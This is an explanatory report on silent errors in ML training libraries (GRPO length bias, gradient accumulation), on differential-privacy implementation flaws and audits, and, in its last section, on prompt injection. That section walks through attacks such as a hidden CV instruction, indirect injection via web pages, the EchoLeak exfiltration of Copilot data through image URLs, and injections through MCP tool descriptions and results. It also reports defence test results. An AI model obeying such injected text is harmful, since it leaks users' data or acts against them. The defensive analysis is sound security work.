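- TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, no longer divides by each answer's length by default. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, its documentation, cites Liu and colleagues as the reason. The default, from a method called DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens, and Mintlify's *GRPO Trainer*, a guide to the settings, marks the original formula as not recommended. The DAPO formula reduces the bias without removing it, because the total still varies. Dr. GRPO is available as an option.
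- verl, a framework for large-scale training, offers Dr. GRPO as a setting that users have to switch on.
- OpenRLHF, a third framework, announced a new training recipe in September 2026 that uses "sample-mean aggregation", which appears to mean averaging within each answer first, as GRPO does.

Researchers disagree about how much the correction helps. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, argue that averaging over all tokens introduces its own bias by linking an answer's length to whether it is rewarded or penalised. If every token counts equally, a 1,000-token answer has ten times the total influence of a 100-token one, so penalties can outweigh rewards when wrong answers are longer. They propose a compromise between the two rules. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected formula to repeat an experiment on learning from right and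 wrong answers, and the trends did not change. The other correction, removing the standard deviation, also has a drawback, because it makes the size of each update depend on the scale of the rewards.

*What Broke & Why*, a guide from November 2026, still presents both divisions as faults to repair. There is a good case for removing the division by length to stop a model from rambling when it is wrong, but much weaker evidence that removing it produces more right answers.

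### A shared ancestor

The length bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five public implementations of PPO, the method GRPO is derived from, including those in TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. They found that all five divided by the length of the answer, which PPO's published formula does not do.

They suspect that the habit of dividing by length came from pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. In pretraining, programmers pack texts end to end into blocks of the same length, so dividing by the length is harmless because it is constant. When programmers reused the code for answers of varying length, the divisor varied too. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for the averaging error in gradient accumulation. When the blocks are equal in length, the average of their averages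 is the true average. These seemingly unrelated errors therefore probably both began in one piece of code that was correct for blocks of equal length, an assumption nobody had written down.

The averaging error remained in other libraries after one was corrected. Limozin and colleagues found it in OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl, all popular tools for fine-tuning. The error also occurs when several processors each average their own share of a batch. verl's developers fixed it in November 2025, more than a year after the publicity around Transformers. OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had it in April 2026, when Limozin and colleagues submitted a correction to OpenRLHF. In March 2026, developers of another framework, SkyRL, were reworking the same calculation in a proposed change on GitHub.

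Errors can also spread through published scores. Limozin and colleagues examined papers that claimed to beat the standard way of training a reasoning model, in which the model learns first from worked examples and then by trial and error. Several had trained their comparison models with affected tools. One of them, Prefix-RFT, took its comparison scores from an earlier paper, LUFFY, so it inherited the errors without running the faulty code.

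Most of the damage came from a separate bug in DeepSpeed, a library that spreads training over many processors. When a user moved part of the work to the main processor to save memory, DeepSpeed passed on the gradient of the first piece of each batch and silently dropped the rest. This was an ordinary implementation error, which entered the code in September 2024, and moving one line fixed it. The table gives the average scores of a model trained on worked examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, over six tests, most of them in mathematics:

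| Corrections made | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3 |
| Averaging error only | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed bug only | 53.4 |
| Both | 54.0 |

With both corrections and the trial-and-error stage added, the standard method scored 57.0 on a set of mathematics tests, ahead of the best published score for a rival method, 53.2. On Llama-3.1-8B, the lead was 43.7 to 21.5. The newer methods might still help if applied after a correct first stage, which none of the papers had tried.

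### Why silent errors last

Training with any of these errors finishes normally, the loss goes down, and the model improves, so no crash shows the programmer where to look. Stevens and colleagues noted in 2017 that existing tools were poor at finding logic errors of this kind because most searched for crashes or for ways to take over a computer.

The effects are also small enough to be mistaken for random variation between runs. Correcting the averaging error alone raised the score in the table by 0.8 points, about the same as the standard deviation over three runs of the same program (0.8 to 0.9). A team that trained one model before the correction and one after it could easily have concluded that nothing had changed. A comparison with verl, which other programmers had written independently, exposed the errors. The fully corrected OpenRLHF scored 54.0, and verl scored 53.8.

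When symptoms of an error appear, people tend to attribute them to something else. Researchers blamed Adam's poor results on adaptive methods in general and interpreted longer answers as a sign of deeper thought. Earlier papers reported that Llama-3.1-8B could not follow a detailed set of instructions, and used a simpler set instead. When trained correctly, the model followed the detailed set without difficulty.

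People's trust in widely used code also helps errors persist. In *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asks whether averaging the gradients is "plain wrong". The reply is that the loss is already an average over the batch, so averaging again is the natural extension. This is true when the batch is split into pieces of equal size, and it would have satisfied most people. Anyone who then checked another library might well have found the same formula and taken it for confirmation.

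Even after a defect is fixed, users may not learn that it affects them. In *DepRadar*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied fixes to Transformers and to Megatron, NVIDIA's library for training very large models. Release notes were often as vague as "fix stability", and updating a library can break other code or force a team to retrain its models. One error in Megatron had skewed training for months before anyone detected it. Their tool identifies which programs a given defect affects, and developers confirmed that silent Megatron defects had affected 12 real programs. The developers of OpenEMMA, an open-source system for autonomous driving, had not known that two defects in Transformers applied to their code.

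Security flaws in ordinary code can spread in a similar way. In January 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the same flaw in libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple. All three libraries passed settings from a downloaded model file to a function in Hydra, a configuration library. Their programmers apparently expected the function only to build parts of a model, but it could run any command named in the file. NVIDIA's library had probably contained the flaw since 2020. Almost 50 of the libraries that Unit 42 found supporting models on Hugging Face use Hydra, though not necessarily in an unsafe way.

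This was an implementation vulnerability, and each company fixed it by restricting what its own library would accept. Unit 42 could demonstrate the problem with a file that ran a harmless command, but to show that an averaging error matters, someone has to train the model again.

### Four dates

| Stage | Adam | Gradient accumulation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First described | November 2017 for weight decay, by Loshchilov and Hutter; 2018 for the proof, by Reddi and colleagues | 2021, by Zhaofeng; rediscovered in October 2024 by Benjamin Marie | March 2025, by Liu and colleagues |
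| First shown on a deployed system | No demonstration on a deployed product. Loshchilov and Hutter measured the weight-decay flaw on standard image networks in 2017 | October 2024, in the Transformers library | March 2025, as the same length bias in five public PPO programs |
| First fix or mitigation shipped | AdamW in November 2017; AMSGrad in 2018 | October 2024, in Unsloth and Transformers | March 2025, with the code for Dr. GRPO |
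| Status in late 2026 | Fixes available but optional. AdamW is common in language models; Adam is still more widely used than AMSGrad | Fixed in Transformers, and in verl since November 2025. OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory were still affected in April 2026 | Partly fixed. TRL's default reduces the length bias, and verl offers the full correction as an option. Its benefit is in dispute |

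## Privacy guarantees that fail in code

Differential privacy is the standard mathematical limit on what a published statistic or trained model can reveal about any one person in the data. Programs achieve it by adding random noise, and a proof shows how much noise is enough. The US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and Microsoft have used it. When a program breaks the guarantee, there is no outward sign, because its output is still a plausible noisy number.

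### How noise protects a record

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be a calculation with random noise in it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ.

ε (epsilon) measures privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. The limit is 2.7 times at ε = 1 and 148 times at ε = 5. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000.

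The right amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the calculation f, which is the most that one record can change its result:

Δ = the largest possible | f(D) − f(D′) |.

A count of patients with diabetes has a sensitivity of 1. The Laplace mechanism, the most common way to protect such a count, publishes f(D) plus a random number x drawn with probability density

(1/2λ) × e^(−|x|/λ), where λ = Δ/ε.

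This curve is a symmetrical peak, and shifting it sideways by Δ changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/λ), which equals e^ε, as the definition requires. At ε = 0.5, λ is 2, so the published count is off by 2 on average. If a programmer underestimates the sensitivity tenfold, the noise is ten times too small and the real ε is ten times the claimed value. The privacy losses from several calculations on the same data add up, so each calculation uses part of a "privacy budget".

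To train a model privately, engineers use DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent that Martín Abadi and others introduced in 2016. At each step the program computes a gradient g for every example in the batch and clips it to a maximum length C:

clipped g = g × min( 1, C/‖g‖ ).

The program clips each example's gradient to a length of at most C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, while one of length 0.3 is unchanged. The program then adds up the clipped gradients, so adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum and uses the result to update the weights. A separate program, the privacy accountant, calculates the total ε over thousands of steps.

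### Free answers that were not free

The sparse vector technique lets an analyst ask a long series of questions and pay only for the few with large answers. It adds noise ρ to a threshold T and fresh noise νᵢ to each answer qᵢ(D), then reports only whether

qᵢ(D) + νᵢ ≥ T + ρ.

It stops after c answers above the threshold. Answers below the threshold use no extra budget, however many there are.

For a run of "below" answers, the proof raises the noisy threshold by Δ. Switching from D to D′ changes each query's value by at most Δ, so this one shift makes up for all the changes. It adds only a single factor to the privacy bound, for the threshold's noise. Lowering the threshold by Δ does the same for a run of "above" answers. The proof cannot do both at once, so when a run contains both kinds of answer, the privacy bound has to account for one kind separately.

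*Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) compared six versions of the technique and found that four did not give the privacy they claimed. Two of these, from 2014 and 2015, counted neither "above" nor "below" results against the privacy budget and put no limit on how many they gave. The 2014 version also added no noise to the query answers before comparing them with the noisy threshold. Suppose replacing one person's record changes two query answers from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0. With the old record, the output is "below, above" whenever the noisy threshold lies between 0 and 1. With the new record, that output is impossible because the threshold would have to be both above 1 and below 0. Anyone who sees it therefore knows which of the two records is in the data, so no finite ε bounds the privacy loss.

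A third version, from Aaron Roth's 2011 lecture notes, published the noisy answer instead of the word "above". The fourth did not scale the noise with c, which made the real ε (1 + 6c)/4 times the claimed one. Researchers who used the technique to find items that often occur together set c between 50 and 400, so the real ε was about 75 to 600 times the claimed value.

These errors were in published methods rather than in particular libraries, so a programmer who followed the papers exactly would have written a program that leaked private data. Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015) first reported the problem in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, although Lyu and colleagues later found a mistake in their proof. Dwork and Roth had published a correct version of the technique in a 2014 textbook. Using it makes the faulty methods of 2014 and 2015 much less accurate,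 and because accuracy was their claimed advantage, Lyu and colleagues consider those results invalid. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) gives a computer-checked proof for a simple version in which the analyst fixes all the questions in advance.

### Gaps in the noise

Proofs about Laplace noise assume that it can take any real value, but a computer stores fractions as floating-point numbers. These have a fixed number of binary digits and are unevenly spaced, with as many between 0.25 and 0.5 as between 0.5 and 1. The textbook way to draw the noise is to pick a random number U between 0 and 1 and compute λ × ln(U) with a random sign. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that rounding in this calculation makes some values impossible and others too common.

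The proof requires every output that is possible for D to be possible for D′ too. Gaps in the noise break this requirement because they fall in different places when the true answer changes. Mironov compares the problem to adding noise that is always an even number, so that anyone who sees the published count can tell whether the true count is odd or even, no matter how large the noise is. In one real case, with λ = 3 and a true answer of either 0 or 1, the output 1.5 + 2 × 2⁻⁵² could come only from 1, and 1.5 + 3 × 2⁻⁵² only from 0.

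Adding more noise does not help much. With the noise scale λ at a million, which should make ε one millionth, a single output was still enough to rule out either 100 or 101 as the true count almost 40% of the time. An attacker could therefore ask many questions while using almost none of the privacy budget. Mironov rebuilt a database of 18,000 records through PINQ, an early system for private queries, with fewer than 1,000 questions and a total ε below one millionth.

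PINQ, Airavat, Fuzz and GUPT, the four general-purpose systems then publicly available, were all vulnerable. They differed in design and programming language but used the same textbook method.

Rounding the noise before adding it, the obvious repair, can make matters worse, because two true answers that differ by half a rounding step then have no possible outputs in common. Mironov's repair, the snapping mechanism, adds the noise first and then rounds the total to steps of roughly λ. It also caps very large values. He proved that the mechanism is private on real floating-point hardware, with a slightly larger ε.

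Later libraries handled the floating-point problem in different ways. Google's drew its noise by a method based on snapping, and IBM's diffprivlib used another sampling method. OpenDP, an open-source project that began at Harvard, classed floating-point noise as an unproven component that users had to switch on. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* avoids the problem by using noise that takes only whole-number values, which computers can represent exactly. But Jin and others found that the time a program takes to draw such noise can reveal the noise's value.

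### Sums that one person can move too far

Even perfectly generated noise can be too small to guarantee privacy. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) examines the most common private calculation, a sum of values that all lie between limits L and U. In exact arithmetic, replacing one record changes the sum by at most U − L, and adding or removing one changes it by at most the larger of |L| and |U|. Every library in the study set its noise by these formulas. The privacy proof fails because it assumes that the program's sum has the same sensitivity as a sum in exact arithmetic.

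Rounding can make a sum change by more than the sensitivity formula predicts. Suppose a calculator keeps only three digits. Once its running total reaches 1,000, it can store only multiples of 10. Adding 4 leaves the total at 1,000, while adding 6 raises it to 1,010, so changing one record from 4 to 6 changes the sum by 10 instead of 2. The order of the records also matters. If the calculator starts at 1,000 and adds 4 twenty-five times, it stays at 1,000, but if it adds the fours first, it reaches 100 and then 1,100. Computers keep more digits but also add more numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, reordering about 25 million records could change a sum by more than eight million times the sensitivity in the formula.

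When a sum of whole numbers exceeds the largest number a computer can store, it usually wraps round to the smallest, as a car's odometer does. One extra record can then move the sum from one end of the range to the other.

Mironov warned about rounding in sums in 2012, but few people seem to have noticed. He suggested Kahan summation, a method of addition that slows the build-up of many small errors. Casacuberta and colleagues found that a single badly placed rounding could defeat this method too.

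The attacks worked on Google's library, diffprivlib, OpenDP and its sister project SmartNoise, and Chorus. PINQ was vulnerable in principle, but the test needed too much memory to finish. In one experiment, guesses about which of two datasets a supposedly private sum came from were wrong in only 3 of 20,000 runs. If each dataset came up equally often, a sum with a true ε of 0.5 would have led to at least about 7,500 wrong guesses.

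The researchers, who belong to OpenDP, told the maintainers and waited 30 days before publishing. All the maintainers said they were working on the problem, and Google's bug programme gave the finding an honourable mention. The researchers had found the flaw while writing proofs for their own library, and began to correct it. One of their repairs converts the values to whole numbers, adds them with protection against overflow, adds whole-number noise, and then converts the result back. Other repairs shuffle the records before adding them, or check in advance that the sum cannot overflow.

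### Random sampling on paper, shuffling in code

The standard proof for DP-SGD assumes Poisson subsampling, in which every record enters each batch independently with a small probability. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, a record has no effect on most steps, and an attacker cannot tell which steps it affected. Because of this uncertainty, the privacy accountant (the method used to calculate ε) gives a much smaller ε for the same noise.

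Most training programs instead shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size, because fetching random records from a large dataset is slow and some hardware needs fixed batch sizes. Each record then appears exactly once in every pass, so the batches are no longer independent, which breaks the proof step that treats them separately. If a record is missing from one batch, it must be in another, which gives an attacker a clue about where it is.

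Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much this matters for one pass of 10,000 batches with δ at one in a million:

| Noise σ | ε reported, assuming random sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

In the first row, the factor e^ε rises from about 7 to nearly 60,000, and shuffling gives barely more privacy than reading the records in a fixed order. The error reverses for a large enough ε, where shuffling has the smaller δ.

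Abadi and his co-authors disclosed the shortcut in 2016, writing that they shuffled for efficiency and assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Others copied the practice. The output of TensorFlow Privacy's reporting function now includes a reminder of the assumption, and Opacus, the PyTorch library for DP-SGD, has an option for true random sampling. Correcting the privacy accountant alone is difficult because nobody has an exact analysis of shuffled training. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) instead changed the training to match the proof, using many processors to sample randomly from large datasets.

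### Catching a false claim by guessing

A privacy audit tests a claim by attacking it. The auditor trains many models, some with a chosen record in the data and some without it, and guesses from each model whether it saw the record. If the claimed ε is true, every method of guessing must satisfy

(detection rate − δ) / false-alarm rate ≤ e^ε.

Suppose an auditor detects the record in 50% of the models trained on it and raises a false alarm on 1% of those that were not. Ignoring the tiny δ, the ratio of these rates is 50, so ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. A claim of ε = 1 is therefore false, because ε = 1 allows a detection rate of at most about 2.7% at that false-alarm rate.

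Some of that ratio could be due to chance, so auditors use the lowest plausible detection rate and the highest plausible false-alarm rate. With 100 models of each kind, 95% confidence gives a detection rate of at least 39.8% and a false-alarm rate of at most 5.4%, so ε is at least 2.0. With 10,000 of each, the lower bound rises to about 3.7. A low bound does not confirm the claim, because a better guesser might produce a higher one.

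Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used an audit to refute a published result. The code for a new training method, Backpropagation Clipping, reached 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits at a claimed ε of 0.21, which appeared to beat earlier work by a factor of 30. The auditors trained 100,000 models on the standard digits and 100,000 more with one extra, deliberately mislabelled image. They guessed that a model had been trained on the extra image if its loss on that image was below 2.64. This gave 4,922 correct detections and 174 false alarms, so ε was almost certainly above 2.79. Training a thousand models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

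The cause was an implementation error. The code divided each example's gradient by the batch size before clipping it, then mistakenly divided the sensitivity by the batch size again. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times too small. The method's inventors accepted the finding and began increasing the noise. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other programs.

Audits also confirmed the shuffling problem. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) measured leaks of up to four times the claimed ε. They also examined two careless kinds of shuffling, found in 2.6% of public repositories for non-private training. In one, the program forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order. This leaked an ε of 1.0 when the claimed ε was 0.1.

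Training thousands of models takes too much compute for large systems. One-run audits take less. The auditor randomly includes or omits each of many test records, trains one model, and guesses which records were included. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) studies the limits of this method and cites evidence that, for some algorithms, the audit's bound stays below the true privacy loss. Annamalai and colleagues avoided one-run audits for a similar reason.

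Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, look inside the program instead. They run it on one dataset and record what goes into and comes out of each noise-adding step. They then run it on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers and force each of those steps to return its recorded output. Everything else should stay identical, and the inputs to the noise should differ by no more than the declared sensitivity. In twelve open-source libraries they found 13 privacy violations, including these:

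| Library | Fault |
|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | Limits extreme values in a copy of the data, then computes from the original |
| diffprivlib | Takes the sensitivity for a regression from the lower limit of a feature and ignores the upper one |
| Synthcity | Adds no noise at all under one combination of settings |
| MOSTLY AI | Runs two noisy calculations but charges the budget for one |
| Opacus | Uses the exact number of records, which the guarantee treats as private |

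Most of these vulnerabilities are in the implementation, not the method. The original research code for a method called JAM had the correct sensitivity, but programmers introduced an error when they moved the method into the Private-PGM library. Moving code can therefore create errors as well as spread them.

Cebere and colleagues gave maintainers 60 days before publishing the details. Someone had reported a similar problem in Opacus more than two years earlier, and it was still unpatched. The tests found no violations in the parts of TensorFlow Privacy, JAX Privacy and OpenDP that they covered, but such tests can miss faults that appear only with other data. The team stopped at the first bug in each program, so the faulty libraries may contain more.

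### Do the gaps matter in practice?

Many of these leaks are hard to exploit. Casacuberta and colleagues used contrived datasets, and most of their attacks need a query system that lets the attacker choose how to transform each record. In the shuffling audits, the largest leaks occurred when the attacker controlled every gradient, which would ruin the model. A weaker attacker measured an ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 clothing pictures but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000, against a claimed ε of 1. The leak through Opacus also shrinks as the dataset grows.

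Some of the claimed guarantees were weak even as reported. Using the published settings of one image model, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 13.54, against a reported 7.53. Even the reported value would allow one person's record to make a result up to about 1,900 times as likely.

Mironov recovered a whole database through a system that reported almost no privacy loss. Some of the other attacks also need no unusual access. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that if a salary table is sorted, the second-highest earner might be able to use a rounding error to work out the chief executive's pay. An audit gives only a lower bound on leakage, so a small measured leak may be a large one that nobody has learned to exploit. People choose differential privacy over simpler protections because its limit on privacy loss covers attacks that do not yet exist, and they lose that protection once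 the proof fails.

False guarantees also mislead people choosing between methods, because a method that adds too little noise looks more accurate than methods that add enough. Backpropagation Clipping and the faulty sparse vector methods both had this unfair advantage.

The objection is most convincing for a model that a company trains once, with large batches, and releases without showing the intermediate steps. It is much weaker for a system that answers strangers' questions about a live database, where an attacker can choose the questions and repeat them.

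### Four dates

| Stage | Sparse vector | Gaps in noise | Sensitivity of sums | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First described | August 2015, by Chen and Machanavajjhala | October 2012, by Mironov | October 2012, as a warning by Mironov; July 2022 in full, by Casacuberta and colleagues | 2016, as a stated shortcut by Abadi and others; March 2024 as a serious gap, by Chua and colleagues |
| First shown on a deployed system | No demonstration on a deployed system; the errors were in published methods | October 2012, on the public version of PINQ | July 2022, on libraries from Google, IBM, OpenDP and others | No demonstration on a deployed product; November 2024 with the settings of published models |
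| First fix or mitigation shipped | 2014, in Dwork and Roth's textbook | Snapping published in October 2012; in Google's library by 2022 | 2022, when OpenDP began its corrections | Random sampling available in Opacus by March 2024; a method for large datasets in November 2024 |
| Status in late 2026 | Fixed in the correct versions; the faulty papers' results do not stand | Fixable with snapping or whole-number noise | Fixable, but auditors found other sensitivity errors in SmartNoise and diffprivlib in February 2026 | Fixable by sampling at random; models trained with shuffling may still carry an ε that is too low |

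## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in data

An assistant built on a language model is at risk whenever it reads something a stranger wrote, such as an email, a web page or a job application. That material may contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model follows as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A recruitment tool asks a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may comply.

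### One sequence, no boundary

The developer of such a tool writes some instructions, s. The software joins them to the user's request, u, and to the outside material, d, and the model computes

probability of each possible next token = f(θ, s + u + d),

where + means placing one text after another. The model applies the same weights θ to the whole sequence. Chat software usually puts markers between the parts to show where each came from, but the markers are tokens too. In training, the model learns to obey text that follows one marker and to treat text that follows another as material to work on. This is only a habit, and an unusual piece of text can override it.

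The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older flaw in programs that use databases. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, pasting whatever a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the database treats whatever arrives in the slot as a value, never as part of the command.

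Parameterised queries stop SQL injection because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model interprets both in the same calculation, which it repeats for every token it writes, and has no earlier stage that identifies the command before it reads the data. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely.

A second difficulty would remain even if a model could label every token correctly, because people often want an assistant to act on what it reads. Someone who asks it to deal with the day's email wants it to move a meeting if a colleague asks, but not to send out the company's accounts if a stranger asks. Both requests arrive as data, so telling them apart takes judgement about who is asking and what the user would want.

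David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to plan for the risk that remains.

### From a private report to planted web pages

The security company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022. It became widely known that September, when Riley Goodside, an engineer, posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence but instead followed a command inside it. The programmer Simon Willison named the flaw "prompt injection" on 12 September. Within days, Twitter users had taken over an automated account that promoted remote working by sending it instructions.

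In these early cases the attacker wrote to the model directly, and the worst result was usually an embarrassing reply. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could also reach the model through material that somebody else asked it to read, which they called indirect prompt injection. They tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser. Hidden text on a page made Bing Chat try to coax personal details out of the user. In this kind of attack the victim is the person using the assistant, and the attacker needs neither an account with the service nor any knowledge of who will read the page.

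The damage depends on what the model can do. A chatbot that only writes text can mislead its reader, while one that can search a mailbox and send messages can leak its contents. Anthropic says that agents that operate a web browser are especially exposed because any page, advertisement or embedded document may contain an injection, and because an agent that obeys one can fill in forms, click buttons and download files. Coding agents read files and bug reports written by other people, and many can also run commands on the programmer's computer. The instructions do not have to be visible as text, since attackers can hide them in a picture that changes when the software shrinks it.

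### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a serious case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they named EchoLeak. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and documents and passing the most relevant ones to a language model. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential files. The instructions would make the model put confidential information into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser would send that information out when it tried to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything.

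The attack got past both Microsoft's existing filter for prompt injections and its restrictions on outside links. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and it became public in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft knew of no customer harmed by an attacker. The fix blocked one way to get data out of Copilot, but it could not make the model separate a stranger's email from an instruction.

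### What the Model Context Protocol inherits and adds

Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a standard way to connect models to tools, so developers would not have to write a new connection for every product. A company that wants models to use its calendar or database runs an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next. The server sends each tool's name, description and list of required inputs, and the agent's software adds these to the text the model reads. When the user states a task, the model chooses a tool and writes the inputs. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which decides whether to call another.

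Outside text therefore enters through both the descriptions and the results, and the model reads it in the same sequence as the user's request. Shi and colleagues observe that MCP enforces no defence against malicious text and in effect leaves this to the model. MCP thus inherits the model's weakness, just as protocols that relied on DES inherited the weakness of that cipher.

Because all MCP servers follow one standard, an attacker can write a single attack that works through many of them. The servers also contain ordinary bugs, which an attacker can now reach by influencing a model. One server, Markdownify, has a tool that fetches a web page and converts it to formatted text. The tool checked little more than whether the address was empty, so an attacker who influenced the model could make the tool request pages from the server's private network. This flaw, CVE-2025-5276, is an implementation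 vulnerability. A contributor added a check, but a user then pointed out that attackers could still bypass it.

Shi and colleagues collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers. About 81% were of this general type, in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation without a proper check. They also read the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers, and only 7% mentioned any security restriction.

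Their own remedy, SpellSmith, adds warnings to the descriptions and asks the model to review its tool calls. Only one of 792 malicious prompts (0.13%) then succeeded. But the warnings are more text in the same sequence, so they depend on the model's tendency to follow instructions in its input, which prompt injection also exploits. The method also assumes that the server's operator is honest, since a dishonest one could put an injection in the tool description itself.

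### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can try to strengthen the habit by training the model to rank instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's and both above anything in a web page or file. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that looks for injections that work. This is a form of adversarial training that uses text instead of altered pictures.

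In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect injections that its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell about 18-fold. The model resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override the developer's instructions. However, GPT-Red also supplies the attacks for these tests, so the test attacks probably resemble the ones used in training.

The security firm Gray Swan runs an outside test, developed with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. It collects attacks that people wrote in public competitions, keeps those that worked on many models, and tries them on new ones. The scenarios include stealing data, destroying data and making payments. These are the chances that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

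| Model | Reported in July 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not yet released | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not yet released | 8.5% |

The July figures are Anthropic's results, as reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September figures come from the two companies' system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Each new model did much better than its predecessor, which is good evidence that training helps.

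The older models, though, did worse in September than in July, most likely because the test had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results. A model that does well against a fixed collection of attacks may therefore do worse once people write new ones.

The number of attempts matters as well. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

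1 − (1 − p)^k.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan test, in which a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the probability of at least one success would be 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, presumably because some tasks are much harder to hijack than others, but repeated attempts still made success much more likely.

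### Filters on what goes in and what comes out

The simplest filter blocks known phrases. David C warns against relying on it because an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways. Anthropic's products use trained filters instead. One, which Anthropic calls a probe, checks web pages, files and tool results for anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on them. In a setting called auto mode, a second filter blocks any action that looks dangerous before the model takes it, so an attack has to get past both filters.

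Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without these filters. The percentages are shares of all attempts, and the figures in brackets count the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded:

| Setting | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Controlling a computer screen | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
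| Browsing the web | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The browsing row uses auto mode and the others use only the probe. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario, or ten for browsing.

In the stronger coding test, the probe stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but it fully protected only two more scenarios, so it would do little to stop an attacker who can keep trying. Anthropic regards this test as far easier for the attacker than real conditions, because Gray Swan had trained the attacking program on the same 40 scenarios. A real attacker would not normally know the target's set-up this well, and 200 attempts might attract attention.

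All the successful attacks in that test came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when Anthropic's separate filter for dangerous hacking requests is triggered. This happened to about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. By switching models, the hacking filter had exposed users to prompt injection, and Anthropic is working on how its filters interact.

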